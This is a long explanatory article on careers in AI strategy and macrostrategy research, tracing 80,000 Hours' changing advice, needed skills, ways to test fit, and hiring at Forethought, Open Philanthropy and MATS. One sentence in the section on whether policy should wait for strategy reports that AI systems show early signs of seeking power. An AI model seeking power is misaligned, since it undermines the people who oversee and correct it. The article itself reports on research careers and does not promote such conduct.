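# Careers in AI strategy and macrostrategy research: the advice of 80,000 Hours

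## What is AI strategy research, and how has 80,000 Hours' advice about it changed?

AI strategy research is the study of how humanity can best handle the arrival of advanced AI, including its political, economic, military and ethical sides. Researchers ask how quickly AI is likely to improve, whether states will race one another to build it, and which dangers deserve attention first. They work at research nonprofits, think tanks, universities, grantmakers and a few AI companies. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives free advice on careers meant to do a lot of good, has recommended the work since 2017, under several names and for reasons that have changed as the technology advanced.

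The organisation publishes career guides and a podcast, makes videos, runs a job board and advises people one to one. 80,000 Hours (2026) describes its audience as English-speaking students and professionals, typically aged 18 to 45, and counts itself part of effective altruism, a movement of people trying to work out how to do the most good. Four other organisations recur in its advice on AI strategy. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a now-closed research group at the University of Oxford that studied big-picture questions about humanity's prospects. GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, began within FHI and now trains newcomers through fellowships in London and Washington. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, is 80,000 Hours' main funder. Forethought is a research group that studies the whole range of problems that very fast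 AI progress might bring.

### Strategy, macrostrategy and governance

The definition of AI strategy research above follows Carrick Flynn's *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017), which adapted it from the researchers Allan Dafoe and Luke Muehlhauser. Flynn was then managing FHI's AI strategy programme and had been its main recruiter for over a year. Miles Brundage, also at FHI, defined strategy differently in *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, which 80,000 Hours published in June 2017. He treated it as the part of AI policy that handles the biggest questions, such as whether we should want AI to be narrowly or widely distributed. Dafoe, in a draft that Flynn quotes, treated policy as one of four parts of strategy. He compared the work to building a city, which requires people to study the price and strength of steel (the technical landscape), the rival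 wishes of residents and developers (politics), the ideal master plan (governance) and the actual measures for building it (policy).

Macrostrategy research has a wider scope than AI. Researchers study which threats and opportunities matter most for humanity's future, how to rank them and what a good outcome would look like. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who wrote 80,000 Hours' *Macrostrategy research*, concedes that the field has no agreed name and overlaps heavily with what people used to call global priorities research, the study of which problems deserve the most effort. The label predates the 2026 review; FHI was advertising "AI Macrostrategy" posts in September 2017. Some of the work Qureshi has in mind is close to forecasting, such as sketching how an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI systems speed up the making of better AI systems) might unfold. Some is closer to moral philosophy,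 such as asking whether people who want to improve the future should concentrate on avoiding bad outcomes at all.

AI governance research is usually closer to decisions. 80,000 Hours described governance in 2023 as the processes, structures and systems through which organisations and societies make high-level decisions. A governance researcher might study what tests a company should run before it releases a model, or how states should control the supply of computing power. Qureshi places macrostrategy several steps further from anything a legislator could act on.

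One question in Flynn's endnotes shows how these levels connect. Ben Garfinkel, later GovAI's acting director, asked how AI might plausibly develop and how policy should differ between the scenarios. AI might improve steadily and piecemeal, as technology did in the industrial revolution, or a sudden breakthrough or an intelligence explosion might take it from roughly the systems of 2017 to ones more capable than humans at nearly everything. Garfinkel thought something between these extremes was more likely. Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky and other writers with competing views had found it hard to convey exactly what they meant. Garfinkel expected any list of scenarios to have the same problem, because terms such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do most or all of the tasks humans can) were so vague.

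Garfinkel wrote that a good list of scenarios would let one say that a policy would help in scenarios A and B but not in C. One example of such a policy could be an idea from *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists* (Wiblin 2017), the first episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. Brundage suggested that AI developers might get access to the latest breakthroughs or computing power only if they accept safety monitoring. Scenario A could be one where several firms advance slowly at a similar pace. The offer would appeal to all of them because each wants what the others have found. In B, progress comes in a jump that takes more computing power than any single firm owns, and the offer still works if the firms have agreed on it beforehand. In C, one firm makes the breakthrough alone with its own computing power and gains nothing by joining. Strategy questions include how likely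 C is and whether anyone can avoid it. How the monitors should do their job is a governance question, which is worth years of study only if something like A or B is a realistic possibility.

### From one career path to two

Brundage wrote his guide for almost anyone who might work on AI policy, including analysts, civil servants, company staff, campaigners and recruiters. He urged people with research experience to consider research first, because there were still few good proposals to promote. He thought the work was urgent because solutions could take a long time to put in place, some questions are easier to settle while AI is weak and fewer interests are entrenched, and nobody could rule out surprisingly sudden advances. He estimated that less than a tenth of AI policy work dealt specifically with highly capable future systems, while a larger and faster-growing share dealt with nearer-term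 issues such as drones and driverless cars. He told Wiblin that policy for machine superintelligence was still at the "high level principles stage", with nothing yet "super actionable".

The next version, posted on 9 November 2021 by 80,000 Hours cofounder Benjamin Todd, still covered researchers and practitioners together. In *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, Todd (2021) based the case less on timing than on three aims: sharing the benefits of powerful AI broadly, keeping it from sharpening military competition, and getting the groups that build it to cooperate on safety. He also argued that the field had too few people, with perhaps 20 to 50 working full time on the technical side of AI safety and "only a handful" on strategy or long-term policy. He thought research suited the few who could rise quickly to the front of a tiny field, while policy positions "could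 absorb hundreds of people". He advised everyone to spend the first few years learning the issues and meeting people, and to hold off pushing for any specific proposal.

By mid-2023, OpenAI's ChatGPT had drawn wide attention to AI and to the case for regulating it, and 80,000 Hours redefined the career path as AI governance and coordination. Policy and strategy research became one of six kinds of work, alongside government, industry, advocacy, auditing and international coordination. The staff still wrote that "there's no roadmap here", but they now thought the world needed concrete policy proposals that somebody could adopt.

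80,000 Hours had ranked risks from AI as its top problem since 2016 while continuing to advise on others. In 2025 it announced that it would focus its active effort on helping the arrival of AGI go well, because it thought AGI by 2030 was plausible and laws and norms were not yet settled. Older pages on other problems would stay up, but the standard for publishing new ones would be much higher. One reader objected that smaller projects could not soon replace a trusted service covering many causes, and asked for the AI work to go ahead under a different name. A staff member replied that a separate site remained possible, but that the main decision was how to use the organisation's existing staff and website.

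That change affects macrostrategy, which used to mean comparing all problems with one another. Qureshi is now "most eager" to see macrostrategy about the future of AI. A footnote adds that whether 80,000 Hours is right to focus so heavily on AI is itself a question for macrostrategy researchers.

In an April 2026 review, Qureshi gave yet another justification for the research: people have probably not spotted every important issue that is coming, may be ranking the known ones badly, and have no concrete picture of a great future to aim at. Probably only dozens of researchers do dedicated macrostrategy work relevant to AI. Qureshi also wrote for a narrower type of reader than Brundage did, someone who enjoys abstract, speculative questions and can tolerate not finding out whether the answers were right.

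80,000 Hours now treats governance as a separate career from macrostrategy. Its *Top career paths* has one entry for macrostrategy research ("Map how AI will transform the world and determine priorities") and another for AI policy and strategy research ("Figure out the policies to address AI issues"). The employers are now mostly divided in the same way. Qureshi names Forethought as the clearest example of an organisation focused on AI macrostrategy, then lists groups such as the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the course of AI, but leaves out GovAI. The current copy of Brundage's guide, which 80,000 Hours edited after 2017, lists GovAI first among the places for long-term research. In the 2026 advice, GovAI appears in 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research*, among think tanks and policy nonprofits. Coefficient Giving is on both that list and Qureshi's.

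The word "strategy" now refers to policy work and has a narrower meaning. Brundage used it for the biggest questions, while 80,000 Hours now uses "strategy and feasibility" for finding out which policies are achievable, what coalitions could pass them and how officials would enforce them. Someone looking for AI strategy in the 2017 sense will mostly find it under macrostrategy.

### Should policy wait for strategy?

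Flynn published his post in September 2017, three months after Brundage's guide, to explain why so many able people could not yet help. The field was asking whether one power or several will lead in AI, how openly researchers should publish, and how arms races start and stop. Such questions overlap, and there were no settled concepts or methods for answering them. Flynn called the work of making them answerable "disentanglement research" and cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom as a model. He thought very few people could do it, and he saw no way to identify them except by whether they had done it before.

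Until they succeeded, researchers on concrete policy had no firm basis for their work. Flynn thought it unclear, for example, whether a country should set up a national AI lab, loosen intellectual property law for machine learning, or impose strict liability for AI accidents. He also thought guessing was dangerous, because legislatures seldom reverse a law they have just passed and an arms race is easier to start than to stop. He therefore thought advocates should wait before pushing for anything beyond three or four recommendations he considered robust, such as funding safety research and avoiding arms races. Meanwhile, he thought most talented people should build career capital, meaning the skills, credentials and contacts that make later jobs easier to get or more useful, and try to reach positions of influence, above all in the US federal government. They could then all act together once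 the direction was clear, perhaps within a very narrow window.

Some readers of Flynn's draft doubted that disentangling was so central. They disagreed with him about how many well-defined questions were already available to research, and how much the answers would contribute to sound policy. If there were plenty of such questions, concrete research did not need to stall.

In the longest reply under the post, a commenter agreed that early choices are hard to undo but saw this as a reason to act early. The commenter argued that delay can do direct harm, as when people die before a city adopts sanitary standards. It also lets others, most of them less concerned with rigour or welfare, get their favoured policies adopted and gain the standing to shape the next round. China had released a national AI strategy only months before, the commenter pointed out, and a Washington think tank was hiring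 for its AI programme. If AI strategists held back, the result would be "less considered policy" rather than no policy. A second commenter doubted that the bottleneck would ever clear, and suggested trying policies and learning from the results.

Both sides were arguing from path dependence. Flynn's conclusion holds only if others don't legislate while careful people abstain, and events since have gone against him on that point. By July 2026, the *Author archive* of 80,000 Hours included a podcast episode on how activists had helped to pass "America's landmark AI safety laws". Those laws passed before anyone had settled the strategic picture, and Qureshi still writes of enormous uncertainty about where AI is heading. Flynn has marked his post "No longer endorsed", without giving a reason there.

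80,000 Hours has also reversed Flynn's order. It now tells policy researchers to start on policies for the largest risks "even before we know what those risks will be". Its *AI policy in the US government* says that ideas are often less scarce than implementation, the drafting and bargaining that turn an idea into a working rule.

Still, legislators can pass the wrong laws. 80,000 Hours gives the example of the US opioid crisis. Congress passed laws in 2016 and 2018 that dealt mainly with prescriptions, but deaths kept rising through 2022 because illegally produced fentanyl had become the main threat. This is close to what Flynn feared. Requiring AI developers to publish their safety plans would carry less of this risk, because it would be somewhat useful in most of the scenarios on Garfinkel's list. There were probably more such policies available in 2017 than the three or four Flynn allowed.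 His advice to build career capital has held up better, at least for young people. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Todd argued that a recent graduate and a senior official have very different leverage and should time their efforts accordingly.

By 2026, strategists had to explain why they should work on speculative questions now rather than later. Qureshi considers the objection that humanity should first survive the threats it already faces, since AI systems show early signs of seeking power and people already use them in sophisticated cyberattacks. On this view, the speculative questions can wait until humanity knows more and may have better AI tools to help. Qureshi replies that no one knows which risks will turn out to be urgent and that it would be unwise to count on automating macrostrategy soon, so some people should look ahead while others deal with the dangers already visible.

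## What skills does the advice ask for, and how can someone test their fit?

In its 2026 review of macrostrategy, 80,000 Hours says researchers need to notice which questions matter, a skill it calls research taste, and reach reasonable conclusions about messy, ill-defined ones. They also need to write well, keep going with little guidance, and enjoy speculative work whose conclusions they often can't check. Anyone studying the future of AI needs a strong understanding of AI. Skill in quantitative analysis and forecasting is helpful but not always essential. 80,000 Hours adds that the best candidates are creative, have unusual analytical intelligence, recognize their own uncertainty, and are willing to change their minds.

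Ajeya Cotra's work on a long report shows why these traits are useful. Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, estimated when transformative AI might arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She described the work in a 2021 80,000 Hours podcast episode, *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. She first asked how much computation it would take to train such a system and when anyone could afford it. But the amount needed changes from year to year as algorithms improve, and Cotra spent about six weeks, much of it "really stressed out", working out how to frame the problem. She settled on asking how much computation training would take with the algorithms of 2020, then separately estimated how algorithms, hardware prices and spending would change.

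The first of those four quantities mattered most by far and was the hardest to defend. Cotra kept drifting towards hardware forecasts, where she could say things "that didn't sound stupid", and at one point wrote ten pages of sound machine learning theory that had little to do with her main argument. She calls this defensive writing. She needed research taste to recognise that the pages were irrelevant, and some nerve to let readers see how much rested on her intuitions.

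Cotra's knowledge of AI mattered because her estimate depended on how long a transformative system would have to work before its trainers could tell whether it had done well. For example, AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft, cost about as much to train as the language model GPT-3, though it was 3,000 times smaller. This was partly because AlphaStar had to play a whole game to get one piece of feedback, while GPT-3 got one for every word it predicted.

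She arrived at a 12 to 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median date of 2055. Nobody could check those figures when she published them, and she found it frightening to be responsible for getting them right. It helped her to redefine the job as building a clear model that other people could put their own numbers into.

### Degrees and track records

The advice on credentials has changed more than once. Nick Beckstead, then a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, said in *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction* (Wiblin, 2017) that no particular field was the natural preparation for AI strategy. He wanted people who were very sharp, had good judgement and cared about how institutions and politics work. Todd set a more conventional standard in 2021, writing that researchers would usually need to be able to get into one of the ten best graduate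 schools in their subject. By 2026, 80,000 Hours said that researchers in academia need a PhD, but it listed no essential prerequisites elsewhere and described employers as often "non-credentialist".

The advice has changed less since 2021 than it seems. Todd was asking for the ability to get into such a school, which is a rough measure of talent, and the 2026 review still counts a top postgraduate programme as evidence of fit. It now also counts other evidence, such as a research fellowship, a think tank job or a record of published writing. Brundage (2024), by then managing a team at OpenAI, wrote that no formal credential would assure him that someone would add value. He called written output the "currency" of AI policy careers. Forethought's staff have backgrounds in computer science, history, economics, physics, philosophy and mathematics.

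Forethought's requirements depend on seniority. *(Senior) Research Fellow*, its advertisement for a hiring round that closed in November 2025, asks senior fellows for a strong record of original research, particularly in poorly understood areas that cross disciplines. They should arrive with their own research directions and make steady progress without much guidance, since often nobody has thought harder about the question than they have. Research fellows can still be developing their views. They need strong quantitative and conceptual reasoning and a history of getting obsessed with a project and doing it well, though the project need not have been research. At first they mostly work with senior colleagues, and they spend 20 to 50% of their time on their own directions.

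A researcher already on the staff, writing about the same openings, added some subtler traits. One was the ability to notice confusion and hold on to it without becoming paralysed, as Cotra did when she refused to write up a question that didn't quite make sense. Another was a willingness to try out a conceptual model, improve it, and drop it if it turns out to be a distraction. Forethought's *Expression of interest* similarly advises applicants to "have a take" even when everything is uncertain, which gives colleagues something definite to argue with, but to treat it as a hypothesis and change their minds quickly.

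### Working days, and working alone

Cotra did much of her work alone on a document. She had no standard for how much work was enough, as newcomers to established academic fields do when they learn what makes a publishable paper, and she nearly always found more to research than she had expected. She regards missed deadlines as inevitable in this kind of project. Open Philanthropy had only three or four people who had thought much about when advanced AI would arrive, and analysts there often found that few colleagues read the reports they had worked hard on. Cotra had the most fun at the start, when she was finding problems in arguments by the organisation's technical advisers and didn't yet have to write something from scratch.

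Research at Forethought is less solitary. Researchers keep most days free for focused work, but on Tuesdays they brainstorm at whiteboards. Forethought also holds optional seminars, and its director meets each researcher weekly. Staff comment on one another's drafts, and junior people openly disagree with senior ones. Mia Taylor, about six weeks into a research fellowship there, said the work was often two people at a whiteboard trying to make sense of a confusing issue. Taylor valued the manager's weekly feedback but sometimes missed the quicker correction that came with empirical research.

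80,000 Hours thinks independent research is usually less effective, because people working alone get less feedback and have fewer ways to reach anyone who might act on their conclusions. One Forethought researcher had previously spent a couple of years on AI governance projects, alone or in loose collaborations, and found that looking for the next project and juggling several at once left little attention for proper thinking. Another found that without colleagues who treat strange questions as normal, it is easy to drift towards easier ones. Their accounts may be skewed, since both were encouraging people to apply to Forethought, and researchers who thrive alone are less likely to work there. But Cotra's difficulties support the same conclusion, even though she had a salary and a manager.

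Beckstead was more hopeful about solitary work. In an appendix to Brundage's 2017 guide, he wrote that a smart, highly self-directed person could plausibly make progress alone because the field was so undeveloped. He recommended trying it for a few months while talking to as many deep thinkers about the issues as possible. Because he was recommending a trial, his advice doesn't conflict with the view that most people do better in a team over the long run.

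### Tests, from cheap to expensive

The easiest way to test fit is to read about the field. Todd suggests noticing whether the reading prompts ideas for new approaches. Brundage thought it was a bad sign if a reader found everything on his reading list boring, and a great sign if they saw gaps to fill.

After that, 80,000 Hours recommends spending 10 or 20 hours on a single research question. This gives a feel for the thinking and may produce a blog post, though it shouldn't be expected to lead to an important discovery. Cotra suggests taking an open question from a published report, or clearly explaining something that others have explained badly, which doesn't require an original idea.

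Beckstead's version takes 50 to 500 hours, or between one week and three months of full-time work. He hoped to see a paper that either surveyed a topic and weighed the approaches to it or explained a smaller piece particularly well.

A fellowship is a larger commitment and can provide a mentor. The closest match to macrostrategy is the Forethought stream of MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. The largest commitment is a job in AI governance or technical safety research, which 80,000 Hours suggests trying before applying for macrostrategy posts. Questions in those fields are more concrete and researchers find out sooner whether they were right, so the job tests research skill well but is a poor guide to whether someone can work without that feedback, as Taylor's experience suggests.

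People can also practise the individual skills. In *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting*, Luke Muehlhauser listed ways to prepare for general research posts at Open Philanthropy, but warned that they might not be worth the time. He suggested writing short, clear explanations of complicated topics, showing the reasoning behind each conclusion, and posting them online for criticism. He also recommended learning basic statistics and microeconomics, and how to evaluate published studies.

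Muehlhauser's list also includes rough numerical estimates and calibration training. A rough estimate could start from Cotra's guess that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. If a system needed 1,000 times more computation than anyone could afford today, cheaper hardware alone would take about ten halvings, or 25 years, to make it affordable. Anyone who expects the system within a decade must be counting on better algorithms or bigger budgets, so those deserve the research time. Calibration training teaches people to give accurate probabilities, so that things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. It is one of the few parts of this work where beginners can quickly find out that they were wrong. Muehlhauser suggests practising on trivia and then in public forecasting tournaments.

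### A 20-hour test, worked through

One question Beckstead wanted answered in 2017 was which milestones would best track progress towards transformative AI, and how likely each was within 5, 10 and 15 years. Suppose a recent graduate spends 20 hours on it. The whole question is too big for that, so she asks only what would best show that AI is speeding up AI research. Before reading anything, she writes down a first answer, the share of a company's code that AI writes.

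She reads for six hours and then spends another eight looking for flaws in her answer. The share could reach 100% while engineers still chose every project and checked every change, and research might go no faster. A better measure might be how long a team takes to achieve a given improvement. But that time could also fall because the company bought more computing power, so she would have to hold computing power constant, and outsiders may not have the figures to do that. She still decides that the second measure is better, and says what evidence would change her mind. She also estimates the probability that research speed on this measure will double within five years. She uses the remaining hours to write a thousand words and send them to two people who know the field, asking where the argument fails.

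It would be a good sign if the question had become more precise, if she could explain why she gave up her first answer, if a knowledgeable reader disputed a particular step instead of asking what she meant, or if she wanted to carry on. Bad signs would include a list of thirty unranked milestones, a tidy summary of other people's opinions, or several accurate pages on how neural networks learn. Failing to finish would mean little, because professionals often overrun.

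### What a short test can reveal

Flynn thought only past success could show who was able to disentangle vague questions. In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, he described this ability as an aptitude that, like a gift for languages or mathematics, did not necessarily go with other talents. He had tried the work himself and failed, and had watched people he thought much smarter struggle with it. He found good work easy to recognise once it was finished, but couldn't say how it had been done. His best advice was to read around, find a topic and "do magic". Jade Leung, who commented on his draft, suggested more specific goals, such as breaking a future scenario into hypotheses that don't overlap and together cover every possibility.

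Even so, Flynn urged people who were unsure of their ability to try a question and send him the result if it went well. This fits his view, because newcomers have no record until they attempt something. Forethought applies a similar rule only to senior fellows. It accepts other evidence from junior fellows, and expects some of them to remain valuable collaborators without ever setting their own agenda. The aptitude Flynn describes may be necessary for leading this research but not for every job in it.

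Twenty hours is still very little time to judge ability. Muehlhauser reported that Open Philanthropy couldn't tell whether most candidates in the 2018 round would fit until about two months into an in-person trial. He doubted that it could usually tell much sooner than four to six weeks. At 40 hours a week, even four weeks is eight times as long as the 20-hour test, and well within Beckstead's range. The assessors struggled partly because the work was ill-defined and they had few finished examples to show people, and someone testing their fit alone has the same problems without an assessor to judge their work.

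An outstanding result can still mean a lot, and Open Philanthropy hired one applicant based on its work tests, without a trial. A mediocre result is much harder to interpret, because it could come from lack of practice or a badly chosen question as easily as from lack of aptitude. Twenty hours should be a better guide to whether someone likes the work than to their aptitude. Someone who enjoyed the work but produced little has reason to try a longer project, preferably with a mentor, while someone who kept wishing for a question with a checkable answer would probably be happier in a neighbouring field.

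## How many jobs are there, and how hard is it to get one?

80,000 Hours warns that very few organisations do dedicated macrostrategy research, and that those that do are very selective and tend to have very small teams. Someone who enjoys the work and is good at it may still find no openings.

### Estimates of the field's size

In his 2021 career review, Todd wrote that until recently it had been very hard to become a researcher in AI policy and strategy without quickly becoming one of the top 30 or so people in the field. In October 2025 Lizka Vaintrob, then a researcher at Forethought, guessed that about 50 people were giving significant attention to the kind of work Forethought does. Forethought had nine staff at the time, six of them researchers. In April 2026, 80,000 Hours estimated that there were "only dozens" of dedicated researchers.

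These figures don't show that the field grew from 30 people to 50. Todd's 30 was a standard for newcomers to meet, and it covered policy research as well as strategy. He wrote in his review that only a handful of researchers worked on strategy or long-term policy, so the 30 must refer to a wider field. Vaintrob's 50 could include people who spend only part of their time on these questions, while the 2026 estimate excludes them. Vaintrob also expected to have missed people, because researchers from different disciplines have no shared language for the work. None of the three estimates came from a survey. Even if Vaintrob missed half the field, though, the total would be only about 100.

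There are fewer salaried posts than researchers, since some people work independently or fit the research around an academic job. If 50 people held such posts, a tenth of them left each year, and the field grew by a fifth annually, there would be about 15 vacancies a year across all employers and levels of seniority. Those rates are illustrative, but doubling both would give only 30 vacancies.

### Open Philanthropy's 2018 round

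The best-documented hiring round in this area is the one Open Philanthropy announced in February 2018 for "generalist" research analysts. Applicants went through a résumé screen, three paid work tests done remotely, an interview and usually a three-month paid trial in person. Muehlhauser reported that more than 100 applicants had very strong résumés and seemed committed to the organisation's mission. He singled out the 58 who did best on the work tests. Open Philanthropy invited 17 people to a trial, and 12 took part. It hired four of them, plus one applicant who didn't do a trial.

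Muehlhauser gave no total for applications, so the overall acceptance rate is unknown. Fewer than one in twenty of the people with very strong résumés got a job. One in three of those who reached the trial succeeded, but getting that far took months and the trial lasted another three. People who didn't get an offer after the trial received three months' severance pay.

These were not specifically AI jobs, and nearly every trialist worked on a large project evaluating Open Philanthropy's farm animal welfare programme. But the round also contributed to AI strategy. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's chief executive, wrote in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* that a major priority for the new analysts would be "worldview investigations", long studies of debatable beliefs on which the organisation's funding depended. His example was the belief that transformative AI had a real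 chance of arriving by 2036, which Cotra later studied.

Muehlhauser concluded that talent was plentiful and that Open Philanthropy was bad at assessing and using it. It lacked training materials, and it usually needed about two months to judge someone's fit, even when they worked in its office. Some of its work tests came from the charity evaluator GiveWell, which had refined them over years. These seemed fair but were less relevant to the job than a new test, which simulated evaluating a possible grant but may have favoured people who already knew certain ideas. Muehlhauser suspected that several of the people Open Philanthropy turned down could excel there later, so a rejection from a round like this is weak evidence that someone lacks the ability.

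Of the 58 best performers on the tests, 90% had heard about the job through several sources in Open Philanthropy's existing networks, and none came through cold outreach. Muehlhauser doesn't say what share of all applicants came through the same networks, so we can't conclude that contacts get people hired. If that share was also about 90%, being connected made no difference to test results. Open Philanthropy also graded the tests without knowing who had taken them, although insiders may have benefited from the test that rewarded familiar ideas.

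The evidence that encouragement matters is somewhat better. Muehlhauser's own judgement was that three of the five people hired had at least a 25% chance of not applying if nobody at Open Philanthropy had urged them to. While the round was open, a prospective applicant asked Karnofsky in *Hi, I'm Holden Karnofsky. AMA about jobs at Open Philanthropy* how to become a stronger candidate for a later round. He suggested achieving something objectively impressive, publishing writing that shows how one thinks, or getting to know people in effective altruism who could give a meaningful referral.

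Contacts probably mattered more in the next round, which Open Philanthropy didn't advertise publicly, according to Karnofsky. The large trial had been more stressful for participants than Open Philanthropy realised, and in 2019 it expected to try out far fewer people and tailor each trial more closely to the person. It had found more talent than it could assess, so it considered fewer people. This was sensible for a small staff but shut out anyone it didn't already know.

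Few rejected candidates have published accounts of the hiring process. *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, a pseudonymous post, describes one person's applications for 20 positions at organisations connected with effective altruism over 12 months, which led to no offers. The post shows how much effort a serious search can take, though one person's record can't establish the odds, and not all the jobs were in research.

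### Closures and current employers

Several institutions that employed macrostrategy researchers no longer exist. FHI closed in 2024. The Global Priorities Institute, also at Oxford, published a research agenda that year and has since shut down. The Forethought Foundation, which William MacAskill co-founded and which is separate from today's Forethought, has also shut down. GovAI survived FHI's closure because it had left the university by late 2021. Open Philanthropy merged its worldview investigations team into a larger group that compares catastrophic risks.

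Some of the people stayed in the field but moved to other organisations. Tom Davidson, who wrote reports on AI timelines at Open Philanthropy, co-founded the new Forethought, where Fin Moorhouse, a former FHI researcher, also worked. Forethought's *Careers* page describes its research as similar in style to the work of FHI and the worldview investigations team. But Forethought is a nonprofit that depends on donations, and it can't offer the academic posts that disappeared with the Oxford institutes.

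80,000 Hours named about a dozen possible employers in 2026. For most of them, macrostrategy is a side activity or the work of a single team. Forethought is the clearest exception. The AI Futures Project comes close, and was expanding beyond forecasts to study what a good outcome would look like. ACS Research studies neglected problems such as gradual disempowerment, the possibility that people slowly lose influence as AI takes over their roles in society. Rethink Priorities had started an AI strategy team that seemed to be focusing on macrostrategy but had not yet published anything.

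The rest have other main purposes. Redwood Research mainly works on controlling and aligning AI systems, though its staff have also published on broader strategy. The Center on Long-Term Risk does macrostrategy under one of its research agendas. Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and Macroscopic Ventures make grants and do some of this research to guide them. The Future of Life Institute and the Foresight Institute each have a team that thinks about positive futures. Rethink Priorities has a worldview investigations team, but most of its work isn't about AI. Someone who joins one of these organisations may therefore spend much of their time on work other than macrostrategy.

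### Why pay to find candidates?

In its 2025 round, Forethought offered research fellows in the UK £80,000 to £105,000 a year and senior fellows £130,000 to £150,000, with more for exceptional candidates. It also offered £5,000 to anyone whose recommendation led it to hire a research fellow, and £10,000 for a senior fellow, if it would not have found the person otherwise. It offered these rewards even though many able people can't find work in the field.

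This is partly because the number of jobs depends on funding as well as on the number of good applicants. During the hiring round, Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) praised the quality of the applications but warned that limited funding might force Forethought to hire fewer researchers than it thought best. Its baseline budget for 2026 was $4.1 million for about 13 full-time staff, and its expansion budget was $5.1 million for about 16. Each extra person would cost over $300,000 a year, including programme expenses and overheads. Compared with that, a single payment of £10,000 is cheap if it brings in someone even slightly better than the next candidate.

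Forethought was also looking for people who might not think of applying. In comments under Vaintrob's post, one colleague said they would most like to hire a researcher who understood AI deeply and believed Forethought was "kind of wrong". Others wanted people with detailed empirical knowledge or expertise in law, physics or political science. One had a shortlist that included someone who didn't believe AI would cause explosive growth. Such people are less likely to read the websites where Forethought advertises, and a referral bonus gives their friends a reason to contact them.

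More applications from the usual places don't solve this problem. In its *Half-year update* for late 2025, 80,000 Hours reported that its job board was sending employers more low-quality candidates than in 2024, though employers' median satisfaction with the board stayed at 8 out of 10. It is also hard to identify good candidates from their applications. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of admissions to the MATS fellowship, found that applications accounted for between 8% and 34% of the variation in the ratings mentors later gave fellows, depending on the cohort. A standard coding test helped predict who got in but not how well they did afterwards. Only admitted applicants were rated, which makes any predictor look weaker than it is. Even so, employers have good reason to value a recommendation from someone who has worked with the candidate.

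There are many promising candidates but few jobs, and employers have no quick way to tell who would do the work well. A recent graduate can have little chance of being hired even while an employer is paying for referrals to other candidates.

Forethought expected to hire at least three researchers from the 2025 round. It hasn't said how many people applied or whom it hired through the round, but the staff list on its *About us* page gives a rough idea of the result. By 22 November 2026 the list had 14 names, nine of them with research titles, up from six researchers a year earlier. Vaintrob, one of those six, was no longer on the list, so at least four researchers must have joined.

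Some of the new research fellows already had substantial experience. Hazel Browne had been a researcher and grantmaker at Coefficient Giving. Linch Zhang had worked at Rethink Priorities and was a visiting scholar at Forethought before becoming a fellow. Taylor, who joined shortly before the round, had spent three years at the Center on Long-Term Risk and had been its interim research director. Forethought advertises the fellowship for people who are still developing their own views, but newcomers may have to compete with people this experienced. Zhang's case also suggests that a visiting post, which can last 3 to 12 months, can lead to a fellowship.

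### Fellowships and openings in late 2026

Fellowships take more people than permanent jobs do, but competition for them has increased. MATS received 878 completed applications for one earlier cohort and 2,210 for summer 2026, according to *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, another part of the same analysis. *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applications for that summer after duplicates were removed, and 126 offers, an acceptance rate of 5.7%. Most rejections came before any mentor had looked at the application. An AI model screened out people who clearly fell short and then scored the rest, and only 804 went on to apply to particular mentors.

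That rate covers the whole programme, most of which is not about macrostrategy. The Forethought stream at MATS listed only three mentors, and its acceptance rate could be higher or lower. Pivotal, which runs a research fellowship in AI safety, said in 2026 that it usually accepts about 3% of applicants and that similar programmes accept 1 to 5%. It still encouraged anyone with a plausible fit to apply, since its main form should take most people less than an hour.

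Permanent openings were even scarcer. In August 2026 Forethought listed one operations job and two standing calls for expressions of interest, but no research vacancy with a deadline. People who send an expression of interest may hear back if they seem an unusually good fit or if a relevant hiring round opens. Coefficient Giving also accepts expressions of interest from people who want to do macrostrategy.

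The next important date for newcomers is 17 December 2026, when MATS opens applications for summer 2027. The programme runs from 1 June to 20 August and provides a $19,200 stipend, with free housing and food. Since autumn 2026, MATS has had a strategy and forecasting track, separate from policy and governance. Applications for GovAI's summer 2027 fellowship closed on 22 November.

### Other routes

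AI governance and technical safety research are the closest alternatives. They can prepare people for macrostrategy, but they also have advantages of their own. Governance researchers are usually more involved in policy circles, and safety researchers at a major AI company have more influence over how the technology develops. However, people who choose these fields give up some of the broad, speculative questions that attract people to macrostrategy, and the MATS figures suggest that newcomers to these fields face stiff competition too.

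There are far more policy jobs, but Todd warned in 2021 that government work takes patience with slow bureaucracies and an ability to maintain relationships with many people. Someone who chose macrostrategy because they like working alone on abstract questions could be badly suited to it. US citizenship helps, and jobs that need a security clearance may require it.

Operations and research management may be easier to enter. 80,000 Hours says that macrostrategy organisations often need people for both, and for communications. GovAI's page for its *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* lists all three among the most in-demand roles in AI governance. The operations job that Forethought advertised in August paid £75,000 to £100,000, nearly as much as a research fellowship, and Forethought thought it could suit an excellent new graduate. The final stage was a paid trial of one to three days,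 compared with three months for Open Philanthropy's analysts in 2018. The job is not research, however. It includes payroll, office management and IT, and someone who takes it only to get close to the researchers may do it badly. Forethought said that a strong performer might move into a neighbouring role, or into a senior operations post at a new organisation.

People who can't find a job can fund independent research with a grant, but 80,000 Hours thinks working alone is usually less effective, and it has the same worry about working at a university. Doctoral students may also struggle to find an adviser willing to supervise unusual questions. Philosophy departments may be the easiest way in, since they tend to give students more freedom to choose their topics.

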